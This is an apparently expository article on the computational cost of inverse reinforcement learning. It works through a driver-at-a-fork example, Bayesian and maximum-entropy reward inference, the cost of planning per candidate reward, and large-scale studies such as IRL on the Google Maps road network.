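# The computational cost of testing value hypotheses in reward inference

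## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do, or from their answers to questions. These wants are usually represented by a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world, or to each action in it. When the evidence is demonstrated behaviour, the task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Engineers want to infer rewards because they often can't write down a suitable one by hand, for instance for a robot that should clean a table. Economists want to infer them to predict what people will do after a tax or a price changes.

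A candidate reward, or value hypothesis, is a guess at a person's reward function. Testing a guess properly means working out how someone with that reward function would act, then comparing the result with what the person did. Working out how they would act is a planning problem, and a search through many candidates has to solve it for each one. Most of the computation in reward inference goes into this repeated planning.

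### A driver at a fork

A driver heading to the office each morning reaches a fork, where one road is short and the other is scenic but takes twice as long. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Its states are the places the driver can be: the fork, the short road, the first and second stretches of the scenic road, and the office. Its actions are the choices available in each state: picking a road at the fork and driving on everywhere else. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Every transition in this example is certain, though a drawbridge on the short road could make one uncertain. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

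A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Comparing policies requires a reward, and we consider two candidates. The "hurry" reward gives −1 for every step on any road. The "scenery" reward gives −1 on the short road and 0 on the scenic one. Both give 0 at the fork and at the office, where the driver stays permanently.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward, after discounting, of taking that action in a given state and acting well afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

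Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. Under the hurry reward, the value of taking the short road from the fork is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the value of taking the scenic road is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) = −1.71.

| | Hurry reward | Scenery reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the short road | −0.9 | −0.9 |
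| Q-value of the scenic road | −1.71 | 0 |
| Probability of the short road (α = 2, explained below) | 0.83 | 0.14 |

### Scoring a candidate against demonstrations

People don't always take the best action, even by their own lights. The common way to allow for this is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the Q-value:

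P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b; R))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b open in state s. The number α stands for how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they almost always choose the best. If the choices are independent once the reward is fixed, the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product of these probabilities over every observed state and action. Bayes' rule then turns likelihoods into a posterior, the probabilities of the candidates after the data have come in:

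P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′)

Here P(R) is the prior probability of the candidate, and the sum runs over all candidates R′. Suppose the driver takes the scenic road on two mornings and the short road on one. The likelihood is about 0.023 under the hurry reward and 0.104 under the scenery reward. With equal priors, the scenery reward has a posterior probability of 0.82.

All the heavy computation is in finding Q(s, a; R). A candidate reward R is only a table of numbers or a set of weights, so its Q-values have to be computed by solving the Bellman equation, in which the value of each state depends on the values of the states after it. This is the planning step. At the fork it took a line of arithmetic, but in general it is "an expensive operation" (Ramachandran and Amir, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2007), and a basic Bayesian method repeats it at every step of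 the algorithm, possibly thousands of times (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

The number of demonstrations matters much less. Once a candidate's Q-values have been computed, another morning's drive takes one lookup and one multiplication. More planning is needed when the problem itself varies between demonstrations. With taxi trips, for example, each destination creates a slightly different decision process, which needs its own planning run. Sampling methods avoid computing the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is hard when there are very many candidates, because they need only the ratio between two candidates' posteriors. They still require planning to compute the Q-values for each new candidate in that ratio.

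### Whole routes and pairwise answers

The Boltzmann model puts probabilities on single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put them on whole routes. When transitions are certain, their formula is

P(ζ | R) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z(R)

where R(ζ) is the total reward along route ζ and Z(R) is the sum of exp(R(ζ)) over every possible route. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over routes match the average features of the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The formula picks out the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits to the least beyond that match.

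The two models can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose there are three equally good routes, one of which splits off at the start while the other two share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. The action-level model gives the first route one half and the others a quarter each, because it divides the probability at each junction regardless of how many routes follow. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-level model. The difference is statistically significant but small, so it is a weak reason to choose one model over the other when computation is limited.

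It doesn't settle the planning question either. The number of routes in Z(R) grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end states, adding up contributions at each junction. This is planning with the maximum in the Bellman equation replaced by a logarithm of summed exponentials. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists reach the same equation by assuming that the person always chooses optimally but knows things the observer doesn't, such as a headache or a parcel to drop off. The economists also assume that these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution.

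Answers to questions call for another formula. If someone looks at two routes and says which they prefer, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that they pick the first:

P(ζ₁ preferred to ζ₂) = exp(R(ζ₁)) / (exp(R(ζ₁)) + exp(R(ζ₂)))

This looks like the maximum-entropy formula with only two routes in the denominator, but it takes far less computation. Both routes are given, so scoring a candidate reward function only requires adding up its rewards along each. Planning is needed only to find the policy that the reward function implies. At the driver's fork, where each action leads to one route, all three models give the same probabilities if they share the same discounting and α. Their probabilities differ once an action can lead to more than one route.

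### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations may not determine the reward, because different reward functions can imply the same behaviour. This is called policy invariance.

The simplest case is adding a constant, such as 2, to the hurry reward in every state, including the office, where the driver then collects 2 per step forever. Both Q-values at the fork rise by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, to 19.1 and 18.29. The gap between them is still 0.81, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change. If the office reward stays at 0, as it would in a program that stops at the destination, the driver receives the extra 2 only while on the road. The Q-values are then 2.9 for the short road and 3.71 for the scenic one, so the preference flips.

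Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function h that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Let h be 3 on the first scenic stretch and 0 everywhere else. Under the hurry reward, turning onto the scenic road now earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on the spot, and the first stretch costs 4 where it used to cost 1. Anyone reading these numbers would conclude that the driver loves turning off towards the hills and then hates being there. But the Q-value of the scenic road is 2.7 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.81 × (−1) = −1.71, exactly as before. In general, shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same h(s), so the choices within that state keep their probabilities. (Adding a constant is the special case in which h is the same everywhere.)

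Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Under the Boltzmann model, however, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling α, so the data can determine the product of the two but not each separately.

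Rewards that imply the same behaviour are equally good only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a new slip road lets the driver skip the first scenic stretch, so that both roads now take one step. Under the original hurry reward, the driver is indifferent. Under the shaped version, if the 2.7 for turning off stays in the table, the scenic road is worth 1.8 and the other road −0.9, and the model predicts that the driver will take the scenic road more than 99% of the time. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which each action's reward is set to the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward always fits the behaviour perfectly, with no search, and is a shaped version of the true reward under the softened model, but it is of little use for predicting behaviour after the environment changes.

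*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. It also shows that observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transitions can determine the reward up to a constant. Within a given environment, two candidates that differ only by shaping will get the same score, so planning for both wastes computation.

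### Where the idea came from

Control theorists were the first to study the problem IRL addresses. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost, which is the same problem in a setting simple enough for algebra. His question grew into the field of inverse optimal control.

Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. Replacing early cost money, while waiting risked a breakdown and the loss of passengers' goodwill, a cost not recorded in any accounts. From ten years of monthly records on 104 buses, Rust estimated the costs that would make Zurcher's choices close to optimal. There was no formula for the likelihood, because each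 setting of the costs implied a different replacement policy, which had to be found numerically. Rust therefore developed the nested fixed point algorithm, which solves the control problem as a subroutine inside an ordinary routine for maximising a likelihood.

In machine learning, the starting point is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among the rewards, they preferred those under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a posterior over rewards, without assuming that there is a single answer or that the expert never errs. Ng and Russell's method is a special case of this approach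 because, given a complete optimal policy, it returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero in most states.

### The two loops

These methods differ in what they count as a good fit, yet most share a structure with one search inside another:

1. The outer loop proposes a candidate from the reward class, the set of reward functions that the method is able to consider.
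2. The inner loop solves the planning or reinforcement learning problem for that candidate and returns the behaviour it implies.
3. The outer loop compares this behaviour with the demonstrations, and uses the result to choose the next candidate.

Rust's outer loop adjusts the reward to increase the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir's method takes a small random step from the current reward and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of posteriors. The maximum-entropy method compares the features of the expert's behaviour with those of the current policy, so if the taxi drivers cover more miles of motorway than the policy does, it increases the weight on motorways. In many later methods, the outer loop is adversarial and selects the reward under which the expert most outscores the policies found so far.

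Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, find it odd that the two loops turn imitating an expert, a relatively easy problem, into a long series of hard ones. If every inner loop runs to completion, the total computation is roughly the number of candidate rewards the outer loop tries, multiplied by the computation needed to plan for one.

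## Estimating the cost before starting

The total computation is the number of candidates times the computation needed to plan for each, and a researcher can estimate both on paper before writing any code. A method also uses two other resources, interaction and human effort. Interaction is the number of steps the learner takes in the environment, and it matters when the transition probabilities are unknown and the learner has to try actions to find out what they do. Human effort is the demonstrations people give and the questions they answer. The tradeoff between these resources depends on the setting. Given a road map, a program can plan the driver's route without any driving, so it needs no interaction. In a simulator, interaction is just more compute. On a physical robot, every step takes real time and wears out parts, so a method that saves computation by trying more actions may be a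 poor choice. A claim that a method is efficient may refer to only one of these resources, so it helps to check which.

### The cost of one test

When the transition probabilities fit in a table, the simplest planner is value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. Each pass through the states, called a sweep, averages over all possible next states for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, a sweep takes about |A||S|² operations.

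A sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. Cutting the error by a factor F therefore takes about

ln F / ln(1/γ) ≈ ln F / (1 − γ)

sweeps. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the error shrinks at the same rate under the softened Bellman equation, so the count also holds for the maximum-entropy model and the economists' models.

In a 12-by-12 grid world with 144 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, cutting the error a thousandfold takes ln(1000) / ln(1/0.95), or about 135 sweeps. Each sweep takes 4 × 144² = 82,944 operations, so each candidate takes roughly 11 million operations. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same cut takes 688 sweeps and 57 million operations, and with 0.999 it takes about 6,900 sweeps. The number of sweeps rises because a discount factor near 1 gives weight to rewards in the distant future, and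 each sweep carries information back by only one step.

Policy iteration avoids most of this dependence on the discount factor. It solves a system of linear equations to find the exact value of the current policy, switches to better actions where they exist, and repeats until nothing changes. Rawat and Rust estimate that each evaluation takes on the order of |S|³ operations and note that a few rounds are usually enough. For 144 states, an evaluation takes about 3 million operations. If four rounds suffice, the two methods take about the same number of operations at a discount factor of 0.95, and value iteration takes nearly five times as many at 0.99. With 10,000 states, value iteration takes less computation, because a single policy evaluation takes 10¹² operations, about 18 times as many as all 135 sweeps of value iteration.

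Both counts assume that any state can follow any other. If each action in the grid world leads to at most five squares, a program that skips impossible transitions needs only 2,880 operations per sweep, so it is worth checking how many states each action can reach before estimating the cost.

How accurate the planning has to be depends on how the Q-values will be used. Suppose they are used to compute the Boltzmann probabilities of demonstrated choices. If every Q-value is within ε of the truth, the log-probability of each choice is off by at most 2αε, and these errors can add up over the demonstrations. Ten times as many demonstrations may therefore require ten times the accuracy, which takes another 45 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.95. Fewer sweeps are often enough in practice, because an error that raises all the Q-values in a state equally doesn't change the probabilities.

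The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* give a proof, credited to Chen and Wang (2017), that any algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy from a transition table needs on the order of |S|²|A| operations in the worst case. In the problem used for the proof, a third of the states give a reward of 1 forever and another third give 0 forever. Each remaining state has a single action that leads to a state with reward 1, and an algorithm has to read through the table to find it. So in the worst case, no planner can be faster than value iteration by much more than a factor of the number of sweeps. Because the bound comes from reading the transition table, which all the candidate rewards share, it doesn't show that a thousand candidates need a thousand times the work of one.

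### Continuous variables

The joint angles of a robot arm are continuous, so they are usually divided into a grid. A grid with N points per variable has Nᵈ states for d variables, and Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Six joint angles at ten points each give a million states, and a single sweep with four actions then takes 4 × 10¹² operations.

In the worst case no method avoids it. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, considered problems with n continuous state variables and m continuous action variables, in which rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly. They proved that the number of lookups any algorithm needs to find all values to within ε grows at least as fast as

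(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))^(2n + m)

State variables count twice in the exponent because a transition probability depends on both the current state and the next one. With three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 7, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 128. The proof shows that if an algorithm makes fewer lookups than the bound, there is a second problem that matches the first at every point the algorithm looked up, but whose values differ so much that no single answer can be right for both. If the process quickly forgets where it started, (1 − γ)² improves to 1 − γ, but the exponent stays the same.

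The original paper also said that the bound extends to finding a good policy. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) wrote that their short argument for this was insufficient, though they still thought the claim was probably true.

Real problems may have more structure than the worst case. According to Rawat and Rust, randomised methods may avoid the curse of dimensionality when there are only a few possible actions, though economists still debate how generally this works. Neural networks can sometimes represent the values with few parameters, but finding the best parameters may be hard. The result is also hard to check, because values that violate the Bellman equation by at most some amount can be wrong by up to 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, which is 20 times at a discount factor of 0.95 and 1,000 times at 0.999. For planning with neural networks,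 the practical way to estimate how much computation a test will take is to run one and time it.

### PolicyWalk, the reference case

PolicyWalk is the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced for Bayesian IRL. Its candidates are lists with one reward for each state, so 144 numbers in the grid world, and each number moves in steps of a fixed size δ. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random list of rewards and find its optimal policy with a full run of policy iteration.
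2. Propose a neighbouring candidate by raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
4. If some other action now beats the policy's choice in any state, run policy iteration for the proposed rewards, starting from the current policy. Otherwise keep the policy.
5. Divide the proposal's posterior probability by the current candidate's. Move to the proposal with probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1.
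6. Go back to step 2. After enough rounds, average the rewards visited.

For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards: V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the policy's transition probabilities. Raising one state's reward by δ therefore adds a known multiple of δ to each value, so step 3 needs no planning. Step 4 plans only when the best policy has changed, and since the change is usually slight, a few rounds of policy iteration are enough. Assuming a full planning run for every proposal therefore overestimates the computation PolicyWalk needs, by an amount that depends on δ. Small steps seldom change the policy, but the sampler needs many more of them to explore the same range of rewards.

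Turning the inferred posterior into behaviour takes only one more planning run. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior.

The number of rounds needed is much harder to estimate. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N for N states, the sampler gets within ε of the posterior in order N² log(1/ε) rounds. For 144 states and an ε of 0.001, this looks like 143,000 rounds, but the proof leaves out a constant factor, which its formulas put at about 10³⁸ for α = 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1/144. Rewards this small also imply a very unreliable expert, whose odds of picking the best action over the worst are at most 1.3 to 1. As Ramachandran and Amir note, scaling the rewards up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But the posterior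 is still based on the unreliable expert, and raising α to compensate makes the constant larger still. The theorem shows that the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of states under these conditions, but it doesn't give a usable estimate.

### Multiplying by the number of tests

A million samples at 11 million operations each require about 10¹³ operations in total. To convert this to hours, we need a measured speed. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, ran a sampler on a grid with 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, using 100 sweeps per plan, or about 4 million operations. The sampler sorted 20 demonstrations into groups that share a reward. Each round tries at least one new reward per demonstration, so 500 rounds involved at least 10,000 plans. The run took 134 seconds,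 or at most 13 milliseconds per plan. At that speed, each sample in the 144-state world takes about 38 milliseconds, so a million take about ten and a half hours.

The same experiments show the risk of stopping early. The demonstrations came from two kinds of expert, but in a test that stopped after 300 rounds, the sampler had settled on three groups. It scored 0.46 on a measure of agreement with the true grouping, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main run, with the same settings and 500 rounds, scored 1. Adding machines reduces the running time but not the total computation, and it can make the results less accurate. Eight parallel workers cut the time for 100 rounds from 41 seconds to 9, but the agreement score fell from 0.80 to 0.14 because the program often failed to match the same group across workers when it merged their results. Katupilla and Lakshminath regard this as a fixable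 fault in the merging step.

Tests take much longer when each one requires deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. If one training run takes an hour, 10,000 tests take nearly 14 months on one machine. A hundred machines could finish in just over four days, but only if the candidates can be tested in parallel. An outer loop that uses each result to choose the next candidate leaves most of the machines idle. Collecting the interactions with the environment can take even longer. At a million steps per run, the 10,000 tests need 10¹⁰ steps, which would take a robot making ten moves a second 32 years. Avoiding this much computation and interaction is one motive for methods such as *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), which trains the reward and the policy once each, from recorded data.

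The number of tests also depends on the reward class. Trying ten values for each of d reward parameters, in every combination, takes 10ᵈ tests:

| Reward parameters | Candidates | Grid world, 38 ms each | Deep RL, 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 seconds | 4 days |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6 minutes | 14 months |
| 6 | 1 million | 10 hours | 114 years |
| 8 | 100 million | 44 days | 11,000 years |
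| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 12 million years | 1 trillion years |

Katupilla and Lakshminath's rewards have 16 parameters, so even their small problem is far too large for an exhaustive grid. Sampling and gradient methods are designed largely to avoid visiting every point, but they don't eliminate the difficulty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes samplers like PolicyWalk as scaling poorly to higher dimensions. The curse of dimensionality therefore applies twice, because extra state variables mean more computation per test and extra reward parameters mean more tests, and the two effects multiply.

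Published complexity formulas can omit the second factor. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) first gives its algorithm's computational complexity as a product that includes the numbers of iterations, demonstrator groups and candidate constraints tested. It then drops those numbers as constants, leaving only states × actions × trajectory length. The shorter formula is valid for describing growth, but an estimate of the total computation needs to include the dropped numbers.

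### Is inferring a reward harder than maximising one?

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that it is "not much harder" in a certain sense. They consider problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps H, and aim to recover the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal. Every reward in that set has the form

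R(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

where V is any function of the state, and A is zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for all others. (The terms in V are potential shaping.) The learner therefore has to estimate only the transition probabilities and which actions the expert takes. After that, any choice of V and A yields a reward that fits, with no search and no planning. If the learner can explore, order H⁴S²A/ε² episodes are enough in the worst case, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted error. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least order H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² on some problems.

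This result is of limited help in choosing among the rewards. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, and the formula doesn't rank the rewards in the set.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) comes closer to the problem of testing candidates. It scores a reward by the best total achievable under it minus the total the expert's policy earns. In its example, a diner values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, and so picks the muffin. A strict test of optimality would reject both a candidate that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake and one that gives the soup 1 and everything else −1, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 2.

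Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without any reward in mind. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the expert's total reward from the demonstrations and uses the exploration data to plan for the highest achievable total. When the states can be listed in a table, on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration are enough to cover every possible reward at once, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For a single reward, the S inside the bracket drops out. With 144 states and a 5% chance of failure, covering all rewards takes about 50 times as much exploration as covering one, if we ignore constants. Testing more candidates then requires no further interaction with the environment, but computation keeps growing because CATY-IRL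 plans once per candidate, so 10,000 candidates need 10,000 plans.

The methods also differ in how much human effort they need. CATY-IRL explores without the expert and needs only a separate set of demonstrations, whereas the online algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs the expert's feedback at every step of its data-collection episodes. Both analyses assume an optimal expert, and Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments, so the formulas show how resource requirements grow more reliably than how large they are.

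A bound on the number of samples is not enough to estimate the compute budget. An algorithm needs at least one operation for every piece of data it reads, but it may need vastly more. *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* gives the example of factored problems, whose transition rules can be described briefly using separate variables. A program can read that description quickly, but planning from it is provably very hard.

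## Making each planning run cheaper

Halving the work in each planning run halves the total computation, however many candidates the outer loop tries. A planner can save work by looking less far ahead or by starting from states the expert visited. It can also stop early, so that the reward changes before the policy is fully optimised for it. These shortcuts usually weaken some guarantee about the answer, and each tends to fail in its own recognisable way.

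### Shorter horizons

The crudest way to reduce computation is to plan only a few steps ahead and ignore everything later. At the driver's fork, a planner that looks one stretch down each road omits the second scenic stretch. Under the hurry reward, it values both roads at −0.9, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5, whereas the full calculation gave the short road 0.83. Under the scenery reward, the prediction stays the same because the omitted stretch earns nothing. With the same three mornings of data, the posterior probability of the scenery reward falls from 0.82 to 0.46, making the hurry reward more probable. A short horizon distorts some candidates more than others, depending on how late their rewards arrive, so the errors don't cancel when we compare them.

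Potential shaping can shorten the horizon a planner needs without changing which policy is best. If the potential of each state is V*(s), the state's value under the best policy, then the shaped reward of an action is Q(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. At the fork under the hurry reward, this gives 0 for the short road and −0.81 for the scenic one, so a planner that maximizes only the immediate reward chooses correctly. But finding V* requires solving the planning problem that shaping was meant to avoid.

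Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, looked for a potential that is partly easier to estimate. They started from a bound on how deep a planner must look, and found that the following potential minimises a simplified version of it:

Φ(s) = ½ (max Q_rand(s, a) + V*(s))

Here Q_rand(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then moving at random, which a learner can estimate by acting at random. The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid world and DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q-values with a neural network, and averaged results over 500 training runs of 50,000 steps each. DQN reached the best policy sooner with the shaped reward than with the original. A third reward, inferred by the maximum-entropy method, implied the same best policy, but DQN trained on it got stuck in a state short of the goal. Rewards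 that imply the same best policy can therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are to plan for.

This doesn't yet reduce the computation IRL needs, as Cooke and colleagues point out. They computed the potential from the true V*, and once V* is known there is little left to plan. They hope an IRL algorithm could refine a rough estimate of V* as it runs.

A more direct way to use such an estimate is to start value iteration from it. Starting from the potential on the original reward produces the same values as starting from zero on the shaped reward, except that the shaped values have the potential subtracted. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the values, and in some problems a first guess takes little computation.

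### Planning on the world's road network

Route finding is one of those problems. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred what drivers want from the routes they took. They believe it was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. The states are 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. The demonstrations are trips that people made over two weeks with the app's navigation running, with 110 million used for training and 10 million for evaluation. An average car trip covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments. As with the taxi trips, each destination needs its own planning run.

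Barnes and colleagues first divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. This shortens the wait and lets preferences differ between regions. Three further changes reduce the amount of computation.

The first concerns the starting values. For each segment, the maximum-entropy planner needs the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes to the destination. It normally starts with information only at the destination, so it needs at least one sweep for every segment along the way. Barnes and colleagues instead start each segment at the reward of its single best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. The best route is one term of the sum, so this starting value is never too high and is usually close. For example, if two routes tie at −5 and the rest are negligible, the planner starts at −5 and the right answer is −5 + ln 2, or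 about −4.3. Training ran 16% faster with no loss of accuracy, because the sweeps still lead to the same solution.

Graph compression saved more time. A graphics processor (GPU) handles the road network as a table with one row per segment and as many columns as the busiest junction has exits, so most of the table is padding. Barnes and colleagues split the busiest junctions into several smaller ones, which let them remove columns without changing the problem. They also merged each segment that has only one exit into the segment after it, since the driver has no choice there. On a test network of about 124,000 segments, merging alone increased training speed from 0.37 steps per second to 0.84, and both changes together increased it to 0.99, or 2.7 times the original speed. Merging adds up the features of the joined segments, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural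 network. The approximation could have worsened predictions on held-out trips, but accuracy barely changed, from .454 to .455.

Operation counts would have predicted these results poorly. Barnes and colleagues tried a format that stores only the turns that exist, without padding, and it was 50 times slower on their hardware. Directly solving a system of linear equations for the expected traffic on each segment was faster than sweeping on networks of up to about 10,000 segments, but no better on larger ones.

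The third change, receding horizon inverse planning, is the most interesting for reward inference because it alters the model of the driver. For the first H steps from any point on the demonstrated route, the planner uses the softened Bellman equation, which takes every alternative into account. After that, it assumes that the driver simply follows the best route. Several older methods are special cases:

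- With H = 0, only the best route counts. This is maximum margin planning, which adjusts the reward until the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a margin.
- With H = 1, the driver picks the next turn with Boltzmann probabilities and the model assumes the best route from there, as in Bayesian IRL.
- With no limit on H, it is the maximum-entropy model.

The softened steps are slow and Dijkstra's algorithm is fast, so H determines how much computation each run needs. Unlike the planner that stopped after one stretch at the fork, this one still counts rewards beyond its horizon, and leaves out only the possibility that the driver might deviate after that point. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes of all the settings and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may actually choose this way, weighing all the nearby options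 and approximating the rest. The accuracy results are consistent with that idea but are not a separate test of it.

A finite horizon loses the maximum-entropy interpretation. The inferred reward is the one that best explains the trips if drivers stop deviating after H turns, and a different reward may explain them better without that assumption. A finite horizon also requires a fast way to find the best path, which a map provides but most robotics problems don't.

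The unlimited horizon can also fail, because routes can circle a block any number of times and the sum over these infinitely many routes may be infinite. A finite horizon rules this out. Suppose a driver can go round a block in either direction before moving on, and each lap has a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with a weight of exp(−nc), so every extra lap multiplies the contribution by 2 exp(−c). With c = 1 this factor is 0.74 and the sum is finite. With c = 0.5 it is 1.21, so the sum is infinite and the model no longer gives usable probabilities. Barnes and colleagues prove that in a general network, whether the sum is finite depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of exponentiated rewards. In training, the problem appeared as large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and they managed it by carefully choosing starting points, learning rates and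 stopping rules.

The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. The learned reward exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and scooters, which the study covered only in nine metropolitan areas, the share of exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

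### The reward class mattered more than the planner

Barnes and colleagues trained each method with four reward classes in the same nine areas, which include Cairo, Manila, Cologne and Orlando. The linear reward has 3,900 parameters worldwide, and the neural network has 144,000. The third class has a separate parameter for every connection in the road network, 360 million in all, and the fourth adds the neural network to these separate parameters. The table gives the share of car trips that each combination of method and reward class predicted exactly.

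| Method | Linear | Neural network | One parameter per edge | Network plus edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | .424 | .424 | .485 | .468 |
| Bayesian (Boltzmann) | .452 | .462 | .490 | .499 |
| Maximum entropy | .452 | .454 | .492 | .501 |
| Receding horizon | .455 | .463 | .493 | .503 |

Moving from the linear reward to the richest class raises the receding-horizon method's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. The three methods that assign probabilities to choices never differ by more than 0.8 points within a column. The choice of algorithm still matters, since maximum margin planning, which needs the least computation, trails the best method by up to 3.9 points. But among the better algorithms, a richer reward class improved accuracy several times as much as a better planner did.

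The receding-horizon method's narrow lead deserves some caution. For cars, it beats the maximum-entropy method by 0.23 points (p = .051), and its advantage for two-wheelers has a p-value of .122. Barnes and colleagues count both as significant, a looser standard than usual, although they note that their test is conservative because all the methods were evaluated on the same trips. They found no significant improvement on a second measure, the overlap between predicted and actual routes.

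Some of the large gain from per-edge parameters comes from correcting the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to favour the gated segment. That helps people who want directions, but it doesn't show what drivers want in general, and parameters tied to particular roads can't be carried over to a new town. The per-edge class on its own also did far worse than the linear reward on another measure, the probability given to the routes people actually took. Its average negative log-likelihood was 26.7, against 3.9 for the linear reward, where lower is better. Only the combined class did well on both measures, with a negative log-likelihood of 2.9.

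### Starting where the expert has been

When the transition probabilities are unknown, as for a robot learning to walk, exploration can take up most of the steps in an inner loop. Swamy and colleagues prove a worst-case bound using a tree of choices with T levels and |A| branches at each level. Each candidate reward gives 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner gets no hint of where to go until it happens on that leaf. In the worst case, an inner loop therefore takes on the order of |A|ᵀ steps, or about 10³⁰ with two actions and 100 levels.

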